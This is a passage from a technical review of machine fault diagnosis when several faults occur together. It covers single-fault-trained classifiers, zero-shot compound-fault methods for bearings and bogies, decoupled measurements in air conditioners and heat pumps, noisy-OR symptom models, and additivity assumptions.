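| (0, 0) | healthy | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| (1, 0) | fault 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | under 0.1% |
| (1, 1) | both faults | 0.3% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| (3, 2) | both faults, more severe | under 0.1% | 99.995% | under 0.1% |

At (1, 1), the near tie is at least a sign that something may be wrong. At (3, 2), where both faults are worse and their effects still add, the classifier misses one of the faults and is more confident than it was on any of its training examples. The percentages compare the three labels with one another and do not measure how close the readings are to anything in the training data.

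Other learned classifiers do measure this. Stanley gives the example of radial basis function networks, which can recognise that no known fault explains the symptoms. So the claim is true of many classifiers, including some very common ones, but not of learning in general. However, if the faults cancel to (0, 0), no method can give a warning from these two sensors, because the readings are familiar.

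A method that can report combinations of faults can more easily mistake a new fault for one of those combinations. Stanley warns that when a fault is missing from the model, such a method may explain the symptoms with a combination of known faults, because it can often blame faults that have only a few symptoms. The combination may fit the symptoms perfectly and still be wrong. Hamscher and Davis observe that a bridge between two wires can look like several independent faults. In Davis's adder, one faulty part from each of the two lists would have explained both wrong sums, and a program that tried pairs of faults before bridges could have stopped there.

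### Assumptions in both kinds of system

The two-sensor machine shows that a diagnosis depends on assumptions about how faults appear. Jung and Krysander identify five assumptions that are common in both model-based and data-driven diagnosis systems. In the table, O(F) is the set of observations that fault mode F can explain, and ∩ denotes the observations two sets share.

| Assumption | Meaning | How the two-sensor machine could violate it |
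|---|---|---|
| Closed world | The system's list of fault modes is complete | A fault that is not on the list occurs |
| Single fault | The list contains no fault combinations | Faults 1 and 2 occur together |
| Limited ways of manifesting | Each fault appears or develops in a limited number of ways | Fault 1 gives (3, 0) after always giving (1, 0) in training |
| Strong discriminability | No observation fits two modes: O(F) ∩ O(G) is empty | Fault 1 masks fault 2, so both together give (1, 0) |
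| Exoneration | No faulty mode can look healthy: O(F) ∩ O(healthy) is empty | The two faults cancel to (0, 0) |

Engineers sometimes make these assumptions on purpose. The single-fault assumption shortens the list of candidates. Some model-based systems identify a fault from the brief disturbance it causes when it starts, which works only if the fault starts abruptly. Exoneration lets a system treat a part as healthy because its fault detector has not triggered. Hamscher and Davis criticised a similar shortcut in 1987, when they wrote that a normal output rarely proves a component healthy. The shortcut works only if every faulty component produces a visibly wrong output for any input, and few components are simple enough to do so.

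Jung and Krysander also count the General Diagnostic Engine's type of algorithm as closed-world, since it considers only the fault modes in its model. With a weak fault model, however, it covers more faults than a classifier does, because the model lists components and allows each to fail in any way, while a classifier lists only particular faults that have been recorded.

A developer who picks a standard multi-class classifier because it scored well on a benchmark may adopt all five assumptions without considering any of them. The classifier must give every case exactly one label from a fixed list, which builds in a closed world and strong discriminability. If "healthy" is one of the labels, exoneration follows, because it is strong discriminability applied to the healthy state. Training only on single faults adds the single-fault assumption, and treating the recordings as representative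 of all fault sizes and operating conditions adds the assumption of limited ways of manifesting.

How much harm the assumptions do depends on how people use the output. Jung and Krysander regard the output of a multi-class classifier as only a relative ranking of its labels. A mechanic can sensibly use that ranking to decide what to check first, but it is dangerous to treat every diagnosis except the top one as ruled out.

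To rule out a diagnosis safely without examples of the fault, a system needs a measurement that the fault does not affect (decoupling). In the two-sensor machine, fault 2 alone never changes sensor 1, so an abnormal reading on sensor 1 rules out "fault 2 alone". Likewise, an abnormal reading on sensor 2 rules out "fault 1 alone". If both readings are abnormal and the machine can have only these two faults, both must be present. The system can reach this diagnosis without a recording of the combination, using only healthy data to decide what counts as abnormal.

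The same reasoning works for machines A and B, where the learned rule had to be wrong at least once. A reading of (1, 1) rules out a healthy machine, each of the three single faults, and faults 2 and 3 together. It leaves faults 1 and 2, faults 1 and 3, or all three faults. This list is less specific than a single label, but it includes the correct answer for both machines.

This is why Jung and Krysander consider decoupling more important than the distinction between model-based and data-driven systems. They treat the two traditional designs as special cases of one architecture. The architecture becomes a typical model-based system when there is no fault data to rank the candidates. If no measurements are decoupled, it can reject only the diagnosis that the machine is healthy, and is otherwise an ordinary classifier. Engineers cannot tell from healthy data alone which faults leave a measurement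 unaffected, so they need another source, such as a mathematical model of the machine.

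## Training on single faults and testing on combinations

A classifier trained only on single faults can report combinations if it has a separate output for each fault, which is called the multi-label form. Alternatively, designers can supply a rule that works out what each combination should look like from its single faults, and the classifier picks the combination that best matches the new case. Researchers have tested both approaches on recordings of combinations that they kept out of the training data.

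### A separate output for each fault

The simplest multi-label design is a set of independent classifiers, one per fault. A classifier chain instead runs the classifiers in a fixed order, and each one takes the earlier outputs as extra inputs. This helps when certain faults often occur together, because detecting one is evidence for the other. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested chains on the part of a ventilation system that conditions and circulates a building's air, in *A hybrid data-driven simultaneous fault diagnosis model for air handling units*. In experiments with six single faults and seven combinations, their chains reached a test accuracy of 99.50% and did better than independent classifiers.

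However, a chain can make combinations harder to recognise if the training data contain only single faults. In such data, whenever one fault is present, all the others are absent. Later classifiers in the chain can learn this pattern and then tend to predict "no" whenever an earlier one has predicted "yes". The chain can still report a combination, but it is unlikely to do so.

Independent classifiers have a milder version of this problem. Recordings of fault 2 are negative examples for the fault 1 classifier, which may therefore learn to count signs of fault 2 as evidence against fault 1. In the two-sensor machine, the rule "sensor 1 reads at least 0.5 more than sensor 2" had this flaw.

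Another design treats each set of faults in the training data as a class, so "inner ring and ball" and "inner ring" are separate labels. This is a multi-class classifier, so it cannot report a set that was absent from training. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MT-CDGAT*, criticise treating a combination as a new type of fault because this ignores the connections between the labels. Their classifier for planetary gearboxes has one part for gears and another for bearings, and combines their outputs. It can therefore report a damaged gear together with a damaged bearing after training on each alone.

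### Bearings with two damaged parts

Vieira and colleagues tested independent classifiers directly, on faults, loads and a speed that had all appeared in training. They used a dataset from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST) with recordings of 33 bearings. Five are healthy, 14 have one artificially damaged part (the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball), and 14 have two. Each bearing ran at about 1,440 revolutions per minute under three loads.

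In each of 100 trials, Vieira and colleagues randomly drew two bearings of each of the seven kinds for training and two others for testing. Keeping the two sets separate matters because a model can otherwise score well by memorising individual bearings. They then removed the bearings with two damaged parts from the training set but kept those in the test set, so six of the 14 test bearings had a combination of faults that the training data lacked.

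Vieira and colleagues used a separate classifier for each of the three possible faults. Each was a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote on the answer, and it used features calculated from the vibration signal. They scored each classifier by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with the fault gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%.

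| | Combinations in training | Single faults only |
|---|---|---|
| Training bearings | 14 | 8 |
| Training bearings with any given fault | 6 | 2 |
| Average AUROC of the three classifiers | 80.50% | 74.80% |

The loss of 5.7 percentage points looks modest, and some of it may be due to the smaller training set rather than the lack of combinations. Removing the combinations took away six of the 14 training bearings and two-thirds of the bearings with each fault. Vieira and colleagues found that a greater variety of training bearings improved the results on every dataset they tried, so a fairer comparison would have replaced the combinations with extra single-fault bearings. However, eight of the 14 test bearings were healthy or had a single fault, so the overall score could be good even if the classifier did poorly on the combinations.

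AUROC also doesn't show which faults the system would report, because that depends on the alarm threshold. To compare the classifiers fairly with a multi-class model trained on the same single-fault data, Vieira and colleagues chose thresholds that matched that model's average false-positive rate. At these thresholds, the classifiers raised a false alarm on about 16.55% of the recordings without the fault in question. They then compiled confusion matrices, which count how often each true state received each possible diagnosis.

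The independent classifiers reported unseen combinations and did best on inner-ring damage with ball damage, the two faults they also detected most accurately one at a time. The multi-class model had no labels for combinations and was clearly worse at detecting inner-ring and ball damage. The missing labels explain only part of that gap, because the independent classifiers also detected these two faults better when both kinds of model were trained on combinations. With that training, their detection rate for ball damage was more than 20% higher than the multi-class model's at the same false-positive rate.

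A false-positive rate of 16.55% would be too high for most workshops. If the three classifiers made their mistakes independently, about 42% of healthy bearings would set off at least one false alarm. Naming an exact pair is also hard, because all three classifiers have to be right. If each also detected, say, 70% of its faults, the system would name the exact pair in only 41% of cases (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.8345). The experiment therefore shows that a learned classifier can sometimes name a combination it has never seen, but a mechanic could not rely on this system.

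### Describing a combination by a rule

Independent classifiers work only if each fault stays recognisable when another is present, and nobody has to write that assumption down. Zero-shot diagnosis forces the designer to state how faults combine. The term means naming a class of fault that has no training examples, with the help of a description of that class. (Some researchers also use "zero-shot" for diagnosing known faults on an unfamiliar machine, as in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, but that is a different problem.)

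The idea came from image recognition. *Addressing Domain Shift via Knowledge Space Sharing* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2023) explains that attributes such as colour and shape can link the classes a program has seen to those it has not. For a machine fault, the attributes might be the damaged component or the cause. This approach suits fault combinations well because a designer can describe a combination by putting together the descriptions of its single faults.

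In *Zero-shot learning for compound fault diagnosis of bearings*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built such a system for damage to the inner ring, the outer ring and the rolling elements. They trained it only on recordings of single faults. It converts each short stretch of vibration into an image showing which frequencies are present at each moment. A neural network learns from these images to distinguish the three faults, reducing each image to a list of 2,048 numbers, called its features.

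The descriptions come directly from the vibration signals. For each single fault, Xu and colleagues took a stretch of signal and replaced every point with a 1 if it was at least one-fifth of the signal's maximum, and with a 0 otherwise. They described a combination by applying a logical OR at each position, which gives a 1 wherever at least one of the single faults has a 1. A shortened, invented example shows how this works.

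| Fault | Description |
|---|---|
| Inner ring | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Outer ring | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Both, by the OR rule | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 |

The system cannot compare a description directly with a list of features, so a second, smaller network, called an embedding, learns from the single faults to translate descriptions into features. Given the description of an inner-ring fault, it should produce numbers close to the features of real inner-ring recordings. Once trained, it can also translate descriptions of combinations, although its training included no recordings of combinations to compare the results with.

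To diagnose a new recording, the system calculates the recording's features and compares them with the translated description of every candidate. The diagnosis is the candidate whose description is closest to those features.

### How well the OR rule worked

Xu and colleagues trained the system on 2,000 examples of each single fault. It then chose the right pair of faults from a list of three pairs 77.73% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they added the triple fault to both the test and the list, accuracy fell to 54.59%, compared with 25% for guessing.

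Accuracy on the three-pair test averaged 74.62% over five repetitions. A baseline without descriptions, which reported the two single faults whose typical features were closest to those of the new recording, reached 59.52%. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the features alone, and the descriptions added 15 percentage points. With only 500 training examples per fault, the method with descriptions did worse than the baseline, at 36.35% against 46.87%.

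The three-pair test is also easier than it sounds, because when exactly two of three faults are present, naming the pair only requires identifying the absent one. The baseline used this by always reporting two faults, so it could never have identified the triple fault.

Xu and colleagues described each fault by using language-processing tools to turn its name, and sentences about it, into lists of numbers. Accuracy stayed at about 33% however much training data they added, because the tools produced nearly the same numbers for "inner ring" as for "outer ring".

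All the training recordings came from an unloaded machine running at 1,500 revolutions per minute. Accuracy dropped when the test recordings came from a slower machine or a loaded one. A change of speed alters the symptoms of the single faults, and a rule for combining faults does not correct for that.

Xu and colleagues chose a threshold of one-fifth of the maximum by comparing how accurately several values worked on the test combinations. The choice changed accuracy by about seven percentage points, so the reported results are probably somewhat better than the system would achieve on combinations not used to tune it.

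More importantly, the engineers supplied the OR rule rather than having the system learn it. The rule assumes that every strong peak caused by one fault is still there when a second fault is present, which is not true of all machines. It supplies what the single-fault recordings of the two-sensor machine lacked, but it may be only a human guess.

A follow-up, *A label information vector generative zero-shot model* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), changed the rule. It divided the signal into five levels instead of two and described a combination by the higher level at each position. It also replaced the embedding with a generator, a network that produces artificial features from a description. On a similar test rig, accuracy was 77.03% on the three pairs, about the same as before, but 65.80% when the triple fault was included.

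The improvement came on the hardest case, in which all three faults occur together. Damage to a rolling element causes weak vibrations that the other two faults easily hide, so the triple fault looks much like combined inner-ring and outer-ring damage. When the 2023 team put the old OR descriptions into their new system, the system did not correctly identify any recording of the triple fault. Five levels keep more information about the strength of each peak than a yes or no.

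### Putting single faults back on the list

Both systems could choose only from a list of fault combinations, so they would have diagnosed two or three faults even in a healthy bearing or one with only inner-ring damage. Such a system would be useful only to someone who already knew that a bearing had a combination of faults but not which one. The 2023 team acknowledged that they had left out single faults and listed this as future work.

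Zhao and colleagues call a test *traditional* zero-shot diagnosis if the classifier chooses only among unseen classes, and *generalized* zero-shot diagnosis if it can also choose the classes from training. *Broad zero-shot diagnosis for rotating machinery* criticises most earlier methods for concentrating on unseen combinations when single faults are more common in practice.

The longer list is much harder for the system, and not just because it has more entries. Suppose that three features measure the signs of three faults. Fault 1 alone gives (1, 0, 0), and the designer's rule predicts (1, 1, 0) for faults 1 and 2 together. But fault 1 partly masks fault 2, so a recording of both gives (1, 0.4, 0).

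| Candidate | Expected features | Distance from (1, 0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Faults 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.08 |
| Faults 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 1.54 |
| Fault 1 alone | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 |

When the list contains only the three pairs, the system picks the right one, even though the rule's prediction was far from correct. When "fault 1 alone" is added to the list, it becomes the nearest candidate and the system misses fault 2.

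Training makes this kind of mistake more likely. The system fits its predictions for single faults to real recordings but extrapolates its predictions for combinations. It also uses the features that best separate single faults from each other, which may not be the ones that reveal a second fault. As a result, it tends to classify unseen faults as seen ones, which Zhao and colleagues call the domain shift problem.

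Designers can counter it in several ways. They can deduct a fixed amount, chosen by hand, from the scores of all the classes seen in training. They can put a gate in front of the classifier that first decides whether a case belongs to a seen class, though Zhao and colleagues point out that such a gate is difficult to train without real examples of the unseen classes. They can also generate artificial examples of the combinations and train an ordinary classifier on these and the real single-fault data.

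Overall accuracy can hide the problem if the test contains many more single faults than combinations. Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean, 2SU/(S + U), where S is the accuracy on seen classes and U is the accuracy on unseen classes. A system that scores 100% on single faults and 10% on combinations has an ordinary average of 55% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

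Newer systems have longer lists, some of which include single faults. *Counterfactual Inference for Generalized Zero-Shot Compound-Fault Diagnosis* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) returns to bearings. *A Stacked Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the air springs and dampers in high-speed train bogies, the frames that carry the wheels. *Zero-shot Diagnosis of Compound Faults Based on Circuit Operational Mechanism* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses faults in three analogue electronic filters. *Multi-source Variable Decoupling Network for Compound Fault Diagnosis of Train Bogie* (Yin, Guo and colleagues) deals with gears and bearings on a half-size model of a metro bogie.

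| Work | Training data | Candidate list | Rule supplied | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (bearings) | Healthy state and three single faults | The same four, three pairs and the triple fault | A combination's description is a weighted average of the single-fault descriptions | 83.14% |
| Yin and colleagues (springs and dampers) | Healthy state and three single faults, all simulated | The same four and three pairs | A combination has the fault locations of both single faults | 82.67% with balanced training data; 73.00% with realistic proportions |
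| Gao and colleagues (circuits) | Healthy state and 8, 10 or 12 single faults | 24, 40 or 60 pairs, no single faults | A fault changes a signal in the same way whether or not another fault is present | 68.43%, 74.70% and 73.27% |
| Yin and colleagues (gears and bearings) | Two single faults and artificial mixtures of them | One pair in each of two tests | The vibrations of the two faults add up | Above 90% and above 95% |

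The tasks differ too much for the percentages in the last column to provide a ranking of the methods. For example, a random guess among 60 pairs would be right 1.7% of the time, whereas every recording in the model bogie tests contained both faults.

To counter the bias towards single faults, the 2025 bearing system decides whether a new recording shows a combination before it looks for the exact diagnosis. It separates the recording's features into a part that depends on the fault and a part that depends on the machine and its operating conditions. It then replaces the first part with the description of a combination and generates the features that the recording would have had with those faults. If these resemble the actual features, the system treats the case as a combination, and otherwise as a single fault or a healthy bearing.

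With 400 training examples per class, this gate was right about 96% of the time for both groups. Accuracy on the seen classes was 92.12%, which gave a harmonic mean of 87.40%, compared with 62.69% for a simpler version without the gate. The system diagnosed 17% of the bearings with both inner-ring and outer-ring damage as having inner-ring damage alone, and these bearings made up nearly all of the combinations that the gate mistook for single faults. The system also mistook 27% of the triple faults for inner-ring and outer-ring damage, so rolling-element damage was still the fault it missed most easily.

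The amount of training data affected accuracy on combinations more than on single faults. Accuracy on combinations was 20 percentage points lower than on the seen classes with 100 examples per class, and 9 points lower with 400. But all the recordings came from an unloaded machine running at one speed, so the experiment did not repeat the test on which the 2022 system had been less accurate.

Yin, Huang and colleagues describe a fault only by its location, which brings zero-shot diagnosis close to multi-label classification. One part of their system predicts the location attributes of each recording and finds the class that best matches them. Another part generates artificial recordings of the three unseen pairs, and a final network combines the two parts. They relied on simulation because high-frequency recordings of faulty bogies are almost impossible to collect.

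Adding artificial examples of the pairs improved a classifier trained only on seen classes by 27.93 percentage points. Replacing them with properly simulated examples added only a further 3.56 points. In this simulated train, a generator trained on single faults was therefore nearly as useful as data on the combinations. It was weaker on some pairs than on others, though, and its examples of a faulty air spring with a faulty anti-yaw damper overlapped with those of a faulty air spring alone.

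Real maintenance records would contain far more healthy recordings than faulty ones, and this imbalance lowered accuracy most on the unseen combinations. With ten healthy recordings for every recording of each single fault, accuracy was 88.11% on the seen classes but only 63.91% on the unseen pairs. A system may therefore seem to work well in service, where most cases are healthy or have one fault, and still misclassify more than a third of the combinations.

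Gao and colleagues apply their rule to recordings instead of descriptions. For each single fault, a network learns to turn the output signal of a healthy circuit into that of the faulty one. To imitate faults i and j together, the system applies the change it has learned for fault j to real recordings of fault i. It also applies the change for fault i to real recordings of fault j, and trains its final classifier on both sets of artificial recordings.

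Their lists are the longest of any method here, and seven earlier methods they tried on the same circuits scored only 13% to 42%. An electronic filter is a favourable case, because the laws of electricity tie its output closely to the values of its components. But the rule would fail on machine B, where fault 1 halves any signal that reaches sensor 2. A healthy machine B has no signal at sensor 2, so a network that learned the effect of fault 1 from healthy recordings would not learn the halving.

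The system for the model bogie combines a separate output for each fault with a rule about combinations. It tries to split a vibration signal into parts, one for each fault. It trains on recordings of single faults and artificial mixtures of them, and must rebuild each signal as a sum of the parts. The tests used one pair of bearing faults and one pair made up of a bearing fault and a worn gear. Yin, Guo and colleagues passed each separated part to an ordinary single-fault classifier and checked whether it recognised the fault. Two competing methods found the weaker bearing fault in 76% and 74% of cases, while the new system exceeded 90%. The tests show that the system can separate two faults when both are present, but not that it would leave one part empty when only one is.

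*A Zero-Shot Framework for Compound Fault Diagnosis in Rotating Machinery* (2025) reports higher accuracies of 94.17%, 88.89% and 94.91% on the unseen combinations in three datasets. Its method includes a constraint that keeps the descriptions of different faults distinct, so that a combination's description still shows which faults went into it. These figures cover only combinations, so they don't measure how often the system would mistake a single fault for a combination. *A shapelet-driven distillation generation method for generalized zero-shot learning* states that existing zero-shot methods become less effective when single faults and combinations occur side by side.

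The choice of rule is the least settled part of these methods. Juan Xu's three bearing systems covered the same three kinds of damage, but the first used a logical OR, the second took the maximum and the third used a weighted average. If one fault causes a strong peak and the other causes none, the OR and the maximum keep the peak at full strength, while an average with equal weights halves it. The networks can correct for some of this difference when they turn descriptions into features, but the researchers could compare their rules only because they had recordings of the combinations.

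## When the effects of faults combine predictably

The OR, the maximum and the weighted average were three guesses about what a combination of bearing faults looks like. For some machines, engineers can instead work out what every combination looks like from the single-fault data. They can do this if the effects of the faults add up, if each fault produces a symptom independently of the others, or if each fault has a measurement that the others do not affect.

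### Effects that add up

Let y₀ be the readings of the healthy machine and sᵢ the shift that fault i causes when it occurs alone. The effects are additive if, for every set of faults F,

y(F) = y₀ + the sum of sᵢ over all faults i in F

One recording of the healthy machine and one of each single fault then give the readings of every combination.

Suppose three sensors all read 0 on a healthy machine. Fault 1 shifts them by (2, 0, 1) and fault 2 by (0, 3, 1), so both together should give (2, 3, 2). If the machine gives (2, 0, 2) instead, the faults interact, and the interaction is the actual reading minus the predicted one, (0, −3, 0). A detector for fault 2 that watches only the second sensor reads 0 and misses the fault. Comparing all three readings with the predictions does not help, because (2, 0, 2) is closer to the prediction for fault 1 alone, (2, 0, 1), than to the prediction for both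 faults, (2, 3, 2).

Additivity is often a fair approximation for small faults. Li and Braun (2007), in *A Methodology for Diagnosing Multiple Simultaneous Faults in Vapor-Compression Air Conditioners*, start from residuals, the differences between measured values and those predicted for a healthy system. They write the residuals as Y = F(X), where X lists the sizes of the faults, and replace the unknown function F with a linear one:

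Y ≈ JX

Each entry of the matrix J is the change in one residual per unit of one fault. If F is smooth, the interaction between two small faults is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. Halving both faults roughly halves the residual shifts each one causes but cuts the interaction to about a quarter, so additive predictions work best for faults caught early. If there are as many residuals as faults and J is invertible, X = J⁻¹Y gives the sizes of all the faults at once. But Li and Braun estimate that measuring J takes n² tests for n faults, and J can differ between two units of the same type. They therefore consider this method practical only for large or critical systems.

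### Symptoms with several possible causes

Some symptoms, such as a warning light or a cough, are either present or absent. If one fault causes the symptom with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, adding the two gives an impossible 1.3. The usual rule for such cases is the noisy-OR:

P(symptom | F) = 1 − the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all faults i in F

Here pᵢ is the probability that fault i alone produces the symptom. The rule assumes that the symptom is absent only if every fault fails to produce it, and that these failures are independent. In the example, both faults fail to produce the symptom with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it appears with probability 0.9. The logical OR rule of Xu and colleagues is the special case in which every pᵢ is 0 or 1.

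A symptom with 20 possible causes needs a table of 2^20 probabilities if every combination can have a different effect, but the noisy-OR needs only 20. Medicine has the same problem because patients often have several diseases at once. QMR-DT, a medical diagnosis model from the early 1990s, used the noisy-OR to connect roughly 600 diseases with about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results.

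An invented example shows how such a model can diagnose a pair of diseases that no doctor has recorded together. Diseases A and B each affect one person in 100, independently. A has a 70% chance of causing a rash, and B has a 70% chance of causing a tremor. Each symptom also has a 0.1% chance of arising from some other cause. For a patient with a rash and a tremor, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 77% that both diseases are present. Exact calculation is slow for hundreds of diseases, because the computing time of the standard exact method grows exponentially with the number of symptoms present.

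Under a noisy-OR, an extra fault can only make a symptom more likely, so the rule cannot describe masking, where one fault hides the symptom of another. When masking occurs, a diagnosis system that relies on noisy-OR will treat the missing symptom as evidence against the hidden fault.

### A separate measurement for each fault

Decoupling requires neither additive effects nor any formula for combining them. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the sizes of the n faults, with 0 for a fault that is absent. A measurement zᵢ is decoupled from all faults except fault i if

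zᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ), whatever the values of the other x's

If every fault has such a measurement, any combination can be diagnosed by answering n separate yes-or-no questions, one for each fault. In the linear case, Li and Braun write this as Z = ΛX, where Λ is a diagonal matrix (all entries off the main diagonal are zero).

The condition "whatever the values of the other x's" is easy to overlook. In the three-sensor machine, fault 1 alone leaves the second sensor at 0, so the sensor would appear decoupled from fault 1 in single-fault tests. But when fault 2 is present, fault 1 cancels the shift that fault 2 causes in that sensor. Like the halving in machine B, this effect never appears in single-fault tests. Those tests can show that fault 1 does not trigger the alarm for fault 2, but they cannot show that fault 1 never suppresses it.

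Li and Braun looked for decoupled measurements in air conditioners, which pump refrigerant around a loop. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which turns to liquid in the outdoor condenser, flows through the liquid line to an expansion valve, and evaporates indoors, absorbing heat. A fault anywhere in the loop alters temperatures and pressures throughout, so the raw readings are strongly coupled.

| Fault | Measurement used to detect it |
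|---|---|
| Leaking compressor valve | Temperature of the gas leaving the compressor, compared with a compressor model |
| Dirty condenser | Airflow through the condenser, compared with normal |
| Dirty evaporator | Airflow through the evaporator, compared with normal |
| Restricted liquid line | Pressure drop along the line, compared with normal |
| Too little or too much refrigerant | A weighted combination of two temperature differences, which moves one way for too little and the other way for too much |

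A compressor leak and a dirty condenser both change the temperature of the gas leaving the compressor. The compressor model predicts this temperature from conditions measured at the compressor, so a dirty condenser changes the prediction too. The difference between the measured and predicted temperatures therefore stays near zero unless the compressor itself leaks. Airflow meters are expensive, so Li and Braun estimated airflow from cheaper measurements.

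They tested the method on a rooftop unit at Purdue University, blocking the airflow with paper and opening or closing valves to imitate the other faults. The tests covered all 41 possible combinations of two to five faults, each at one level of severity. The system identified exactly the right faults in 37 tests. In the other four, it gave two false alarms and missed two faults, all involving the restricted liquid line. It needed models of healthy operation and the direction in which each fault moves its own measurement, but no recordings of fault combinations.

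The liquid-line measurement was the weakest because it depended on an estimate of the pressure just before the expansion valve. The model behind that estimate becomes inaccurate when the valve reaches the end of its range. A shortage of refrigerant can cause this, and so could disturb a measurement meant for a different fault.

Full decoupling is not always necessary. If z₁ depends only on fault 1, z₂ on faults 1 and 2, and so on, a technician can diagnose fault 1, repair it or subtract its effect, and then diagnose fault 2. Li and Braun call this unilateral decoupling.

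A measurement can also lose its decoupling when the machine switches between heating and cooling. *Decoupling features for diagnosis of reversing and check valve faults* (Li and Braun, 2009) extended the method to heat pumps, which can do both. Its measurement for a leaking reversing valve, the part that switches between the two modes, relies on the assumption that only vapour enters the valve. In one type of heat pump, a mixture of liquid and vapour usually entered the valve during heating, and the measurement did not work well. It could still reveal the fault under many conditions during cooling.

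### Tests with two to four faults

Hu, Chen and Yuill (2023), in *Experimental study of liquid line temperature drop as a fault feature*, tested a simpler sign of a restricted liquid line, a drop in temperature along it. If the restriction lowers the pressure enough, some of the liquid boils, which cools the line. They combined restrictions with the wrong airflow, the wrong amount of refrigerant, and a gas that does not condense. They ran 117 tests with two to four simultaneous faults on a heat pump and 77 on an air conditioner.

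The other faults rarely looked like a restriction. When there was no restriction, the temperature drop in the heat pump stayed below the alarm threshold of 1.5 °C in most tests with two faults and in every test with three. However, the combined effect of the faults was not the sum of their individual effects.

| State of the heat pump | Temperature drop | Shift from healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5 °C | 0 |
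| Light restriction | 1.9 °C | 1.4 °C |
| Some non-condensable gas | 0.5 °C | 0 |
| Both, if the shifts added | 1.9 °C | 1.4 °C |
| Both, as measured | 3.9 °C | 3.4 °C |

This interaction makes the restriction easier to detect but its severity harder to estimate. A severe restriction alone gave 5.3 °C, so a technician who knew only the single-fault figures would think 3.9 °C indicated something much worse than a light restriction.

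Too much refrigerant had the opposite effect. The extra refrigerant tends to keep the liquid further below its boiling point, so the same restriction is less likely to make it boil. In the heat pump, this could hide a light restriction. In the air conditioner, it weakened the sign of even a severe restriction, although the sign returned when non-condensable gas was also present. Boiling starts only past a certain threshold, and near such a threshold the linear approximation fails even for small faults.

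Combining faults seems to affect the size of a change more than its direction. In *Effects of multiple simultaneous faults on characteristic fault detection features*, Hu and Yuill (2021) tested an existing method of estimating the amount of refrigerant in a heat pump. With two to four faults present, the method usually still showed whether there was too much or too little refrigerant, but its estimates of the amount were less accurate. The same kind of estimate also performed well in *Multiple simultaneous faults' impacts on air-conditioner behavior* (2022), where the faults reduced cooling capacity by as much as 42%. The smaller effect on direction may help explain the good results on the rooftop unit, since Li and Braun's method uses only directions and thresholds.

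Results for other equipment are similarly mixed. In *An experimental study of the behavior of a model variable refrigerant flow system*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues imposed two and three faults at once on an air conditioner with five indoor units. Some effects on its readings reinforced each other, some offset each other, and sometimes one fault dominated. Domanski and Henderson simulated a year's operation of a house with a heat pump and found that, depending on the faults, the effects of a combination were additive, little different from those of a single fault, or much more than additive. These results are for performance and energy use, and effects on sensor readings need not combine in the same way.

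Some fault combinations are too dangerous to test. Zhou and colleagues left non-condensable gas out of their combined tests because it might have caused an explosion. Hu and colleagues skipped some combinations that would have exceeded the equipment's safe limits, for example by overheating the compressor.

### Vibrations from gears and bearings

Vibrations can add up even when the features calculated from them do not. Suppose two faults each produce a vibration of strength 1 at the same frequency. If their peaks coincide, the total has strength 2, but if the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other, the total has strength 0. A classifier that uses only the strength at each frequency therefore cannot predict the combined strength from the two separate ones.

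A gear fault can also change the vibration of a bearing, for instance by varying the load on it. If a bearing vibrates at 100 hertz and its strength rises and falls ten times a second, the signal is

(1 + 0.5 cos(2π·10t)) · cos(2π·100t)

Multiplying this out gives the original vibration at 100 hertz and two weaker ones at 90 and 110 hertz. This is called modulation. The two extra frequencies come from the product of the two effects, so adding the separate vibrations would not predict them.

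Mubarak, Gebremariam and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch fusion framework with graph attention networks for compound fault diagnosis*, cite earlier work in which combined gear and bearing faults modulate, interfere with and mask one another. Their own system's accuracy on a half-size subway drivetrain was 95.1% for single faults, 87.1% for combinations within one component and 82.4% for combinations across components. Interaction may explain part of the decline, but accuracy would fall somewhat even without it, because two independent diagnoses that are each right 95.1% of the time are both right only 90.4% of the time. The stage of the system that combines data from different components according to their mechanical connections improved accuracy by 12.4 percentage points on combinations across components and brought no comparable gain elsewhere. This suggests that those combinations had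 signs that no single component showed.

### Which recordings are enough

Learning theory gives a more exact account of when training data determine an unseen combination. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, consider inputs with several attributes, such as the type of bird in a photograph and its background. For a machine, the attributes would be the faults, each present or absent. They assume that the probability of readings x, given the attributes z₁, …, zₘ, has this form:

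p(x | z) = exp(−[E₁(x, z₁) + … + Eₘ(x, zₘ)]) / Z(z)

Each E is an "energy", which is low for readings typical of that attribute. Z(z) is a constant, set for each combination so that the probabilities total 1. The important restriction is that no energy depends on two attributes at once.

Additive shifts fit this form if the readings also contain normally distributed noise that is the same in every state. Expanding the squared distance from the expected reading produces a term that contains the shifts of two faults, but that term does not depend on x, so it can go into Z(z). An interaction such as (0, −3, 0) adds a term that depends on both faults and on x, so the assumption fails.

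Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model of this form that is exactly right for every training combination is also right for certain unseen ones. These are the combinations that can be built by adding and subtracting training combinations with weights that total 1, a set they call the discrete affine hull. For two faults,

both faults = fault 1 + fault 2 − healthy

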